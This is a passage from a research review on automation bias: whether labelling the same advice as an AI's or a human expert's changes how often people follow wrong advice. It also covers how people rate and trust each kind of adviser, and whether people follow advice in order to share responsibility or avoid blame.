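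*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in an experiment on computer security. The researchers gave 57 master's students in computer science eight reports about software flaws from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Students had to judge how likely attackers were to exploit each flaw, and every report ended with a recommendation of "medium" or "high". In half of the reports, the researchers had switched the recommendation to contradict the centre's rating. Each student saw some recommendations attributed to "A. Milliband", a senior analyst with more than 15 years' experience, and some to "HackHunter", an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores.

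Students' odds of disagreeing with the algorithm were about 1.9 times their odds of disagreeing with the analyst, which would be the difference between rejecting 49% of recommendations and 33%. They were not significantly more likely to reject the switched recommendations than the original ones (p = 0.071), so they had trouble telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, whatever the source.

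This looks like a general fall in agreement under the machine label, but the regression does not test whether the label affected right and wrong recommendations differently, and van Gerwen and colleagues do not report separate rates of following wrong advice. The labels also described different expertise. Fifteen years of experience may have impressed students more than unspecified "high accuracy scores", whereas AI-Hire's human counterpart was a new colleague. This fits the evidence that the human adviser's stated expertise can determine which source people prefer.

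A much larger experiment used both labels, but its published results don't include the comparison needed here. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After each of ten decisions, most received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The two descriptions were identical apart from the source, and about half of the recommendations were wrong.

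The researchers report how often people switched answers, but combine switches toward right and wrong advice. In their main regression, people seem to have switched 4.5 percentage points more often with the AI. That figure is misleading because the comparison group appears to include about 10,000 decisions for which people received no advice and could not switch, which makes the AI look more persuasive than it was. If people had switched at the overall rate of 23% under both labels, including those decisions would still have produced a gap of about 4.6 points.

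The other results also suggest little difference on average. People switched most often for the human when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

The table brings together the rates of following wrong advice that can be worked out for each label:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed, machine label | Wrong advice followed, human label |
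|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil and colleagues, students | 25% | About 45% | About 38% |
| Cecil and colleagues, employees | 25% | About 45% | About 42% |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 25% | About 50% across both labels | Not separate |
| Gaube and colleagues, other physicians | 25% | About 62% across both labels | Not separate |
| Bogert and colleagues, word puzzles | 50% | Gave up 5.7% of right first answers | Gave up 2.9% of right first answers |
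| Van Gerwen and colleagues | 50% | No rate, but more disagreement overall | No rate |

The levels can't be compared across rows, because they depend on how convincing the wrong advice was. Among the X-rays, for example, wrong advice did more damage when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss abnormalities.

### What a null result can exclude

When an experiment finds no significant difference between the labels, its margin of error shows how large a difference could still exist. If the X-ray experiment split its radiologists evenly, about 69 saw each label. Each answered two cases with wrong advice, for a total of about 138 answers per label. If radiologists followed half of the wrong advice, the margin of error on the difference between the labels is about 12 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a 10-point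 difference, such as radiologists accepting 55% of wrong diagnoses labelled as AI and 45% of those labelled as human.

The result does rule out a very large effect, such as physicians accepting most wrong advice from the AI while rejecting nearly all of it from Dr. Johnson. The radiologists showed little scepticism even toward the supposed colleague, so the main problem can't be that doctors abandon their usual scepticism when the advice comes from an AI, which is a common worry about medical AI.

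The results for human-resources employees are similarly uncertain. The AI label could have raised their acceptance of wrong verdicts by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 5. This range includes both zero and the 7-point difference found among students, so the second experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

Researchers need about 770 answers to wrong advice under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 38% and 45%. The experiment with students had about 480, and the one with employees had about 320. Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, so these counts overstate the evidence.

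Making a larger share of the advice wrong would provide more responses to wrong advice, but people might notice that the adviser was poor and stop listening. Gaube and colleagues made only two of their eight diagnoses wrong because they thought any system a hospital used would be right more often than not. Recruiting more people avoids this problem, but physicians are hard to recruit and have little time.

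A researcher who wants to show that the label makes no practical difference should first decide how large a difference would matter. If a five-point difference would matter to a hospital, the whole margin of error has to lie within five points of zero. No published comparison on wrong advice comes close to meeting this standard. The nine-country aircraft survey probably could, because it should contain about 20,000 decisions with wrong advice under each label, which would be enough to estimate the difference to within about one point.

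### Professionals and lay people

Professionals sometimes follow wrong advice less often than other people, but there is little evidence that the machine label affects them differently. Radiologists accepted fewer wrong diagnoses than physicians from other specialties, but the label had no significant effect on either group. In the hiring task, human-resources employees did slightly worse than students when the advice was wrong, though they averaged only about three years in the field.

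Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences.

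The researchers also report lower figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians. These seem to be the wrong advice that people followed as a share of all AI advice, half of which was right. That would explain why they are about half as large. By either measure, cadets made fewer than half as many commission errors as civilians.

This comparison uses only the AI label, and the cadets may resist all advice. They changed their answers only about half as often as civilians overall, and the label made almost no difference to either group:

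| Answers changed after advice | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Civilians | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Neither difference was significant. A summary table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. The adviser's training had more effect on the cadets, who changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% when it was still in training. Among the civilians, the adviser's training made almost no difference.

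Military education and familiarity with AI may have made the cadets better calibrated, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill. The civilians also did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

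In the computer-security experiment, students with security experience disagreed with recommendations less often than other students did. The researchers found no sign that this difference depended on whether the recommendation was wrong. Perhaps the experienced students recognised the reasoning in the reports and found either rating plausible.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated their experiment with Dutch civil servants. Like the earlier participants, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. But they did not follow advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype. The researchers suggest that civil servants had become more alert to the problem because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits.

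## Does the label change how people decide, or only how they rate the adviser?

Most of the experiments on wrong advice recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. A recruiter who accepts an AI's verdict at a glance and one who accepts it after rereading the CV both count as agreeing. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 2025) timed people as they accepted or rejected advice about X-rays, to see whether the label affects the decision itself.

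Two online experiments each had 46 people in the analysis. Each person judged 196 images of arms, legs, hands and feet, half of which showed a broken bone, and then judged the same images again with a different adviser. A line above each image gave the advice, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second. It was right about 65% of the time in the first and 60% in the second.

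People took longer to respond to advice with the AI label, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second, but they agreed with it about as often. In the first experiment, they accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the labels. In the second, the researchers report a difference only for images without a fracture. When the advice correctly said nothing was broken, people agreed with it 92% of the time under the radiologist label and 88% under the AI label.

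Van Maanen and colleagues describe the slower answers as algorithm aversion. If aversion means relying less on a machine's advice, they found none in the first experiment and very little in the second. They brought in the radiologists to make the aversion stronger, but the delay was only about half as long as in the first experiment. Different people took part in each, so the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people slow down because they think the human is better.

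### A race between agreeing and disagreeing

To explain the delay, the researchers fitted a linear ballistic accumulator, a model that predicts both what people choose and how long they take. Each possible answer, here "agree" or "disagree", has its own running total of evidence. Both totals rise in a straight line while the person considers the image, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Leaving out random variation:

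response time = (threshold − starting point) ÷ accumulation rate + non-decision time

The accumulation rate is how fast the evidence for an answer builds up, and the threshold is how much evidence the person needs before answering. The starting point is where the evidence total begins, so someone inclined to agree starts closer to the "agree" threshold. Non-decision time is the time spent on everything else, such as pressing the key.

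A change in any of the four could make people slower, but each would affect their answers differently:

| Possible effect of the AI label | Speed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accumulation rate for the correct answer | Slower | More mistakes |
| Higher threshold for both answers | Slower | Fewer mistakes |
| Starting point further from "agree" | Slower to agree | Less agreement with all advice |
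| Longer non-decision time | Slower by a fixed amount | No change |

Van Maanen and colleagues had predicted a higher threshold under the AI label, and their estimates mostly support this. When people agreed with correct advice in the first experiment, the distance from starting point to threshold was 3.51 units under the human label and 3.90 under the AI label. At the estimated rate of 4.01 units per second, the extra 0.39 units take about 97 milliseconds to cover, close to the observed delay of 90 milliseconds. In the second experiment, the extra distance was 0.19 units, which takes about 41 milliseconds.

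The rate at which people accumulated evidence hardly differed between the labels, so they seem to have extracted evidence from the X-rays equally well under both. The researchers also found no sign that the label changed people's initial leaning toward agreeing or disagreeing. They conclude that people were more cautious with the AI's advice, not that they thought it less reliable.

The evidence for a higher threshold is much weaker in the second experiment. The table shows the estimated probability that the threshold was higher under the AI label, where 50% would mean no evidence either way:

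| Response | Compared with other participants | Compared with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with right advice | 99% | 82% |
| Disagreeing with right advice | 82% | 31% |
| Agreeing with wrong advice | 94% | 70% |
| Disagreeing with wrong advice | 93% | 83% |

The label's effect was also small compared with people's general tendency to agree with advice, which the researchers put at 5 to 30 times larger. Their published averages support this for wrong advice, where the ratio is roughly eight or nine, but not for right advice. When the advice was right, people in the first experiment needed nearly as much evidence to agree as to disagree, and in the second they needed more to agree.

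### How firm is the case for caution?

The delay is more certain than the explanation that the label changes the threshold. The researchers compared eight versions of the model, all of which let the label change the distance to the threshold but not non-decision time. If the AI label only added a fixed pause, that pause would probably have appeared as a higher threshold in these models.

People also set a threshold before they know whether the advice is right, so the threshold shouldn't depend on whether it is. But in the best-fitting versions, it did. In the first experiment, the distance for agreeing with a human was 3.51 when the advice was right and 2.58 when it was wrong. The estimated distances may therefore reflect something besides caution.

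Even the delay is less certain than it looks. The statistical analysis allowed some people to be slower than others overall, but assumed that the label slowed everyone by the same amount, which tends to overstate certainty. A coding error in the first experiment also made the human advice right in 67% of cases and the AI advice in 64%, but this probably mattered little. Wrong advice slowed people by 125 milliseconds, so three more wrong answers in a hundred would add only about 4 milliseconds to the average time for AI advice.

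The researchers did not ask whether participants believed the labels, though they mention similar studies in which up to 95% of people did. A bigger concern may be that they advertised the experiment as a job validating an AI for image recognition. People who think they were hired to validate an AI have good reason to check its answers more carefully, even if they would trust it elsewhere.

A similar model gave a different result when people had to choose whom to ask. In *A race to belief* (2025), participants chose between AI and human informants in 30 situations. Their preference appeared in the rate at which they accumulated evidence, which favoured the AI for questions of knowledge and the human in social situations. The starting point was almost neutral for both. The findings are compatible because the evidence in that study was about which source suited the situation, while the evidence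 in the X-ray experiments was mostly in the image. People may prefer one source when deciding whom to ask and still judge a particular answer on its merits.

### Does a slower answer mean more checking?

If people used the extra time to check the X-ray, they should have accepted more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. The first experiment found no such difference. In the second, the only difference the researchers report is that people rejected correct advice slightly more often when it was labelled as the AI's. The extra time therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy, but it was less than a tenth of a second, so any gain might have been too small to detect.

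Longer response times don't always mean better judgment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longest when an AI's prediction came with an extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations also increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Some of the extra time may have been spent reading, because timing began only when the whole explanation was on the screen. Some participants may also have thought hard about the explanation and been persuaded by it.

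*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to accepting and rejecting advice, which offers a way to distinguish checking from hesitation. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, so d′ shows how well people tell the two apart, and a negative c means that they accept advice readily. The first row below uses the average acceptance rates from the first X-ray experiment, and the other two are invented:

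| What the AI label does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows people without changing their answers | 82% | 26% | 1.56 | −0.14 |
| Makes people check more | 85% | 23% | 1.78 | −0.15 |
| Makes people reluctant to agree | 79% | 23% | 1.55 | −0.03 |

The results for wrong advice alone would not separate the last two rows, because people accept 23% of it in both.

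An experimenter can't tell from answers alone whether people looked at the evidence. They could track participants' eyes, or hide parts of the X-ray until participants click on them, and measure how much participants inspect under each label. Participants who look at more of the image before answering are checking, while those who look at the same parts but wait longer to press the key are probably hesitating. Asking how confident they are would also help, since someone who has checked should usually be more confident than someone who has only hesitated.

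The X-ray study had no group that saw the advice without a named source, so its results also can't show whether the AI label slowed people down or the human label sped them up. The gap could come from wariness of AI or from accepting a radiologist's word too quickly.

### Persuaded by an adviser they disapprove of

Ratings of an adviser can differ between labels even when people's decisions don't. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) gave people two legal dilemmas: whether to grant a prisoner parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and rated their support again. The argument was labelled as coming from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor".

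In the first study, 196 people each saw one kind of adviser. Arguments moved their support by about 5 to 9 points, with no significant difference between the AI and the human. But people approved of the AI less than the human, with scores of 54.1 versus 62.0 in the parole case (p = 0.064) and 49.1 versus 59.0 in the insanity case (p = 0.02).

Seeing a single adviser might have hidden a preference, so in the second study 211 people read opposing arguments from a human and an AI about the same case. The two were again about equally persuasive, while approval differed by more than before:

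| Second study | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, parole case (0–100) | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Approval, insanity case (0–100) | 68.7 | 45.4 |
| Trust in competence and reliability (0–5) | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| Trust in moral qualities such as integrity (0–5) | 3.48 | 2.54 |

The difference in approval disappeared when Aydin and Malle controlled for moral trust, but only halved when they controlled for trust in the adviser's competence. Participants seem to have objected to the AI mostly on moral grounds. The first study's wording may have encouraged this, because it asked participants how much they approved of "the AI advisor giving this particular advice". Someone who thinks an AI shouldn't be used in a courtroom could disapprove and still find its argument convincing.

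Aydin and Malle propose that people assess the content of advice separately from its source. In their data, how much people approved of an adviser was unrelated to how much they changed their opinion. This supports the proposal less than it seems to, because the paper doesn't make clear how they scored the changes. If they counted upward changes as positive and downward ones as negative, people persuaded by arguments for a decision would cancel out people persuaded by arguments against it.

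The finding of equal persuasion is more convincing, but it comes from arguments that the researchers chose for their similar strength. Readers could judge these arguments for themselves. A bare verdict, like those in the X-ray experiments, gives them less to judge, so the source might matter more. Participants also had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

Ratings can also differ between groups of people. Prahl reports that Waern and Ramberg (1996) found that Indian car mechanics trusted an automated system's advice less than a human's, while mechanics from another country trusted it more. Prahl suggests that the second group may have been more familiar with technology. The computers that advised mechanics in 1996 were also very different from current AI.

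### Replacing a person with a machine

In *Out with the humans, in with the machines?* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021), people forecast with help from a human or a machine, and some had their adviser replaced by the other kind halfway through. Prahl's dissertation appears to give an earlier account of the same experiment, under the title "Utilized but Despised".

The analysis included 675 people, who each made 20 forecasts from graphs. Some managed hospital supplies, such as deciding how many gloves to order in each size. Others planned humanitarian relief, such as dividing food between two refugee camps. The human adviser was described as a doctor with ten years of relevant experience, and the machine as a program built on ten years of data. A computer calculated all the advice from the participant's own forecast, so everyone received advice of the same relative accuracy. The advice was usually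 better than the participant's forecast.

After ten forecasts, people rated the human as more expert than the machine (d = 0.36) and the human's advice as more useful (d = 0.62). Their use of the advice differed much less between the two, which fits Himmelstein and Budescu's finding that stated preferences did not predict use. In the hospital task, the average weight of advice was 0.54 for the doctor and 0.50 for the program, a borderline difference (p = 0.051). The relief task showed no significant difference. The 308 people in the hospital task appear to be the same people as in Prahl's replacement experiment described earlier, so the two do not count as independent evidence.

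Replacing a human with a machine widened the difference in ratings, mainly in the relief task. In both tasks, people's feeling of indebtedness to their adviser fell by almost a point when a machine replaced a human, and rose by 0.7 to 0.9 when a human replaced a machine. But in the second ten forecasts, the researchers found no significant overall difference in how much people used the two kinds of adviser.

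A person can reasonably feel that she owes a program nothing and still use its forecasts. The lower usefulness ratings are harder to explain, because people used the program's advice almost as much as the human's. Perhaps they judged the advice by its source when filling in the questionnaire, but by the number itself when making a forecast. They may also have known so little about gloves or refugee camps that even an adviser they rated poorly seemed better informed than they were.

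### Confidence in forecasts for the 2024 Olympics

People's confidence in their own answers can also differ from their opinion of the adviser. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Participants made their forecasts in July 2024, shortly before the football, handball or field hockey tournament began. For each match, they saw an estimate labelled as an AI's, one labelled as an expert's, or no estimate. The researchers set each estimate above or below a realistic value, with the high and low versions about 15 percentage points apart.

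Participants gave different answers depending on the measure:

| Measure | AI label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between forecasts after high and low estimates | About 5.4 points | About 4.1 points |
| Confidence in one's own forecast (1–6) | About 0.1 higher | About 0.1 lower |
| Named as the most helpful source | 17.3% | 29.0% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156), so there is no clear evidence that the AI influenced forecasts more. The difference in confidence was statistically significant overall, but it came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29, and was close to zero in football and handball. The researchers had not planned to test the sports separately, and it is unclear why field hockey would differ.

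About half the participants said neither source had been the most helpful, but their forecasts still differed by 2.7 points depending on whether they had seen a high or a low estimate. They may not have noticed the estimate's influence, or may have thought they would have given the same forecast without it. Either way, asking people afterwards which adviser helped them is a poor way to find out whose advice they used.

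The greater confidence with the AI label also makes the X-ray results harder to interpret. If a machine label generally made people hesitate, we might expect them to be less confident, but these forecasters were more confident or about the same. But the tasks are very different, and neither study reports both response times and confidence.

The label sometimes affects people's decisions more than their ratings. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research in which people were more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to act on it. A researcher who had only asked for ratings would have missed this effect, but would have overestimated the label's effect on decisions in the legal and forecasting studies.

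## Do people follow advice in order to share the blame?

A doctor who follows a colleague's advice and harms a patient can say that the colleague agreed with her. People may follow advice partly to have that excuse, or to feel less responsible if things go wrong. Either motive could make them respond differently to human and machine labels, even if they think both advisers are equally accurate. Diffusion of responsibility is one of Mosier and Skitka's explanations for automation bias, but it doesn't predict which label people will prefer.

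If people follow advice in order to share the blame, and only a person can be blamed, they should follow advice more when it is labelled as coming from a human. This is because someone who blames a computer is still the only person involved who could have known better.

But a machine could also protect people from blame better than a human adviser. Outsiders may consider it diligent to follow a tested system but careless to follow a colleague's hunch. People may also feel less responsible when they work with a machine, because they expect it to do the checking. Either effect should make people follow advice more when it is labelled as coming from a machine.

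These motives can cancel out, so people who follow advice equally under both labels may still care about blame. A preference for one label also doesn't show that blame is the reason. To find out whether blame matters, researchers have to measure responsibility or, better, vary it.

### How responsible people feel

The idea that people take advice to share responsibility comes from research on human advisers. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then tested them with advice but without feedback. Everyone took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, presumably to improve their answers. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that these participants seemed to be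 sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

It is reasonable to infer that people follow advice partly to share the blame, because an adviser doesn't become more accurate when more is at stake, and someone who wanted only the best estimate would give the advice the same weight each time. But combining two opinions takes effort, which people may save for the judgments that matter most. Experienced participants also took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. People may feel less need to be polite to a program, so they could follow its advice less for a reason unrelated to blame.

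In *Do patients trust computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006), participants imagined having various medical problems and decided whether to have an operation after receiving a recommendation from a physician or a computer program. They were more likely to follow the physician's recommendation. They also expected to feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and this difference was larger when the recommendation came from a physician.

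The difference in felt responsibility statistically accounted for part of the preference for the physician. This is the most direct evidence that people follow a human because a human can take some of the responsibility. But trust could explain both results. A patient who thinks the physician knows best will tend to follow the advice, and will also feel that she had little choice. In a second study, participants trusted the physician more than the program to make a good recommendation, and they were more eager to make the decision themselves when the advice came from the program.

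In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had 399 people play a dictator game, in which one side decides how much money the other gets. The sessions were held in 2016 at the University of Jena in Germany and used real money. Some participants chose alone between an equal split, worth €10 to each person, and a selfish one, worth €12 to the decider and €2 to the recipient. Others decided with a second person, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made the second person's choice, although that person was still paid. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

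Before learning the outcome, about 61 active deciders in each group rated how responsible they felt from 0 to 100, and how guilty they would feel if the selfish split took effect. The differences below come from Kirchkamp and Strobel's 2018 working paper, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Rating | Deciding alone, compared with deciding with a person | Deciding with a computer, compared with deciding with a person |
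|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Responsibility for the recipient's payment | +5.5 (−4.0 to 15.1) | −3.1 (−13.7 to 7.5) |
| Responsibility for the second person's payment | No second person | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Guilt | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

Participants felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with a person than when they decided alone, and about 16 points less when they shared it with a computer. This counts against the idea that only a person can share responsibility. Participants chose the selfish split most often with another person, less often with the computer and least often alone, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

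The 18.7 points in the third row probably have little to do with blaming machines, because when the computer chose for the second person, she could no longer protect her own payment, and the participant was the only human who could affect it. This result may help explain why an earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", while the 2019 abstract reports none.

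The game differs from taking advice because each decider could block the selfish split, so a participant who shared the decision actually had less control over whether it happened. An adviser can't block anything, and a doctor who follows an AI still makes the final decision. A computer that copies how often people choose each option is also about as similar to a human partner as a machine can be.

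Other evidence on teams is mixed. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experimental studies, describes one experiment in which people were more willing to deflect responsibility to automated teammates than to human ones. This supports the idea that machines dilute responsibility more than humans do, but the experiment also concerns shared work rather than advice.

### How much responsibility people assign to the adviser

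If people want an adviser who can share the blame, they should care whether the adviser can be responsible for anything. In their three online experiments, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey also asked participants to rate how far the adviser took responsibility for its actions:

| Average rating | Human expert | AI | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 5.08 | 3.66 | 3.40 |
| X-rays | 5.07 | 2.68 | 2.99 |
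| Chemical plant | 4.42 | 2.81 | 2.80 |

People assigned much more responsibility to the human in every task. They did not assign significantly more to the AI than to the conventional system, although the researchers had expected them to because an AI learns by itself.

In the loan task, participants assigned the human 1.4 points more responsibility than the machine, but there was no visible difference in how closely they followed the two sets of recommendations. If responsibility determined whose advice people followed, they should have followed the human more. This is useful evidence against the blame explanation, but it isn't decisive, because nobody was going to hold participants to account for a bad loan. People may care about having someone to blame only when they expect to be blamed themselves.

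Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while still thinking of them as tools. But active assistants received more credit than blame, so they would not be much use to someone who wants to share the blame for a failure.

### Whom outsiders blame

People may follow a machine's advice because they expect outsiders to judge them less harshly if they do. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, tested whether outsiders are in fact less harsh. In their second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient had a bad outcome. Depending on the version, the doctor had agreed with a computerised decision aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it or not used one.

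Participants found the doctor less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it. If he had defied it, they found him about as much at fault as if he had not used one. The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted how harsh a layperson would be. Protection from blame can influence doctors' decisions only if they know about it, and these students seemed to know about it.

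In a malpractice trial, following a diagnostic aid may affect the punishment more than the verdict. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*) sent adults across the United States a DVD of a mock trial about suspected appendicitis. Jurors were more likely to side with the physician if the decision to operate fitted the patient's symptoms. Whether he had used an aid made no difference to the verdict. But among jurors who found him liable, those who saw him defy the aid were more punitive than those who saw him follow it.

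The aid in this trial was the Alvarado Score, according to a 2006 conference abstract by Arkes, Shaffer and Medow. It assigns points to symptoms and test results, which a doctor can add up on paper. Jurors may therefore have punished the physician for ignoring an established medical rule rather than for ignoring a machine.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient had been harmed. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, physicians could reduce their liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but those who rejected advice to give nonstandard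 care and gave standard care got no similar protection.

Physicians gave standard care in both of these cases, so participants can't have been judging them on that alone. Following the AI seems to have protected physicians as well. A physician could have both kinds of protection by accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but only one when it recommended something unusual.

Radiologists can also face more blame because an AI was right. In a 2025 study of more than 1,300 participants, people were more likely to hold a radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could be worse for radiologists than missing something without any AI. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to report whatever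 the AI marks, even if she thinks it is probably harmless. Whenever the AI was wrong, she would make a commission error out of fear rather than trust in the AI.

This extra blame on the radiologist was smaller when participants knew the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Without those figures, people may assume that an AI is rarely wrong, and so struggle to see why anyone would overrule it.

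Radiologists can also reduce blame by checking more carefully. In a follow-up study reported by Penn State in March 2026, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had made a mistake while working with an AI. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. If doctors know this, fear of blame might lead them to take a second look rather than defer to the AI.

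Most of these studies don't compare a machine's advice with the same advice attributed to a person, as a label experiment must. They show that outsiders are harder on a doctor who ignores good advice from a decision aid, but jurors might be just as hard on one who ignores a senior colleague. Following any respected source could therefore protect a doctor from blame.

Research on doctors' reputations has compared advice from computers with advice from colleagues. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested whether patients object to the computer itself or to a doctor needing outside advice. In the studies that Chugunova and Sele review, observers thought doctors less qualified if they relied on automated support, but not if they consulted colleagues. A doctor who worries about looking incompetent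 therefore has reason to prefer a colleague's advice, although she may be safer in a lawsuit if she can show that she followed the machine.

### What happens when people have to answer for their decisions

If people follow a machine's advice to avoid responsibility, holding them accountable should change how much they rely on it. Chugunova and Sele report that people show less automation bias when researchers stress people's responsibility and accountability for monitoring the machine. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

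This result fits the idea that people check less because they feel the machine has taken over some of their responsibility. It doesn't support the idea that they follow a machine to look diligent, since people who expected to explain themselves should then have followed it more. But accountability probably makes people more careful whatever their reasons for relying on the aid. A student who relied on it only to save effort would also check more if she had to explain her mistakes. Without a group that had a human aid, researchers can't tell whether accountability reduces reliance on machines in particular.

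Aghazadeh and colleagues varied both the source of the advice and the pressure to justify a decision. In an experiment from the early 2020s, they asked 410 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others needed it for a business loan application, where a lender would examine the figure. Participants then saw an estimate 6% below their own, from either an estate agent called Val Jones or an online algorithm called eValEstate. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price.

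| Weight of advice | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, accuracy not stated | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Algorithm, accuracy not stated | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Estate agent, 90% accurate | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When participants did not know the adviser's accuracy, reporting to a lender increased the weight they gave the algorithm by 0.19 but had no effect on the weight they gave the agent. We would expect this if people think following an algorithm looks more diligent. But when participants knew the accuracy, reporting increased the agent's weight by 0.12 and the algorithm's by only 0.05. Across the whole experiment, the effect of reporting to a lender did not differ significantly between the two advisers (p = 0.40).

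People may follow whichever advice they can defend, which would explain both halves of the table. An algorithm seems objective even without a track record, while an agent's opinion may need one. Once borrowers can point out that the agent is right 90% of the time, they can defend her advice just as easily. This explanation is speculative, partly because the evidence from the lender setting is mixed. When accuracy was not stated, the weight given to the algorithm's advice clearly rose in that setting (p < 0.01), but the evidence that it rose more than the weight given to the agent's is borderline, judging by the spread of the published results.

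A smaller follow-up with 101 people supports the first part of this explanation. All were reporting to a lender and chose between the two advisers without knowing their accuracy. When Aghazadeh and colleagues told them to produce an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% when the goal was an accurate estimate. Participants also thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. They may have chosen the algorithm because it would look better to the lender, or just because they had been told to be objective and believed it was more objective.

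The main experiment doesn't isolate accountability either. Participants who reported to a lender worried only slightly more about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale), probably because no real lender would see their answer. The two settings also gave participants different aims. An owner deciding whether to sell wants to know what a buyer would pay, while a borrower wants a high value that the lender will still believe. A borrower might therefore accept a lower estimate to make the application more convincing, not to share blame.

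### A test of whether responsibility is the cause

None of these studies shows that responsibility causes people to follow one label more than the other. Promberger and Baron found that felt responsibility was correlated with following advice, but they did not vary responsibility separately from the source. Aghazadeh and colleagues varied the setting, but this changed more than accountability. The studies of jurors show that people have a reason to follow advice, but not that they follow it for that reason.

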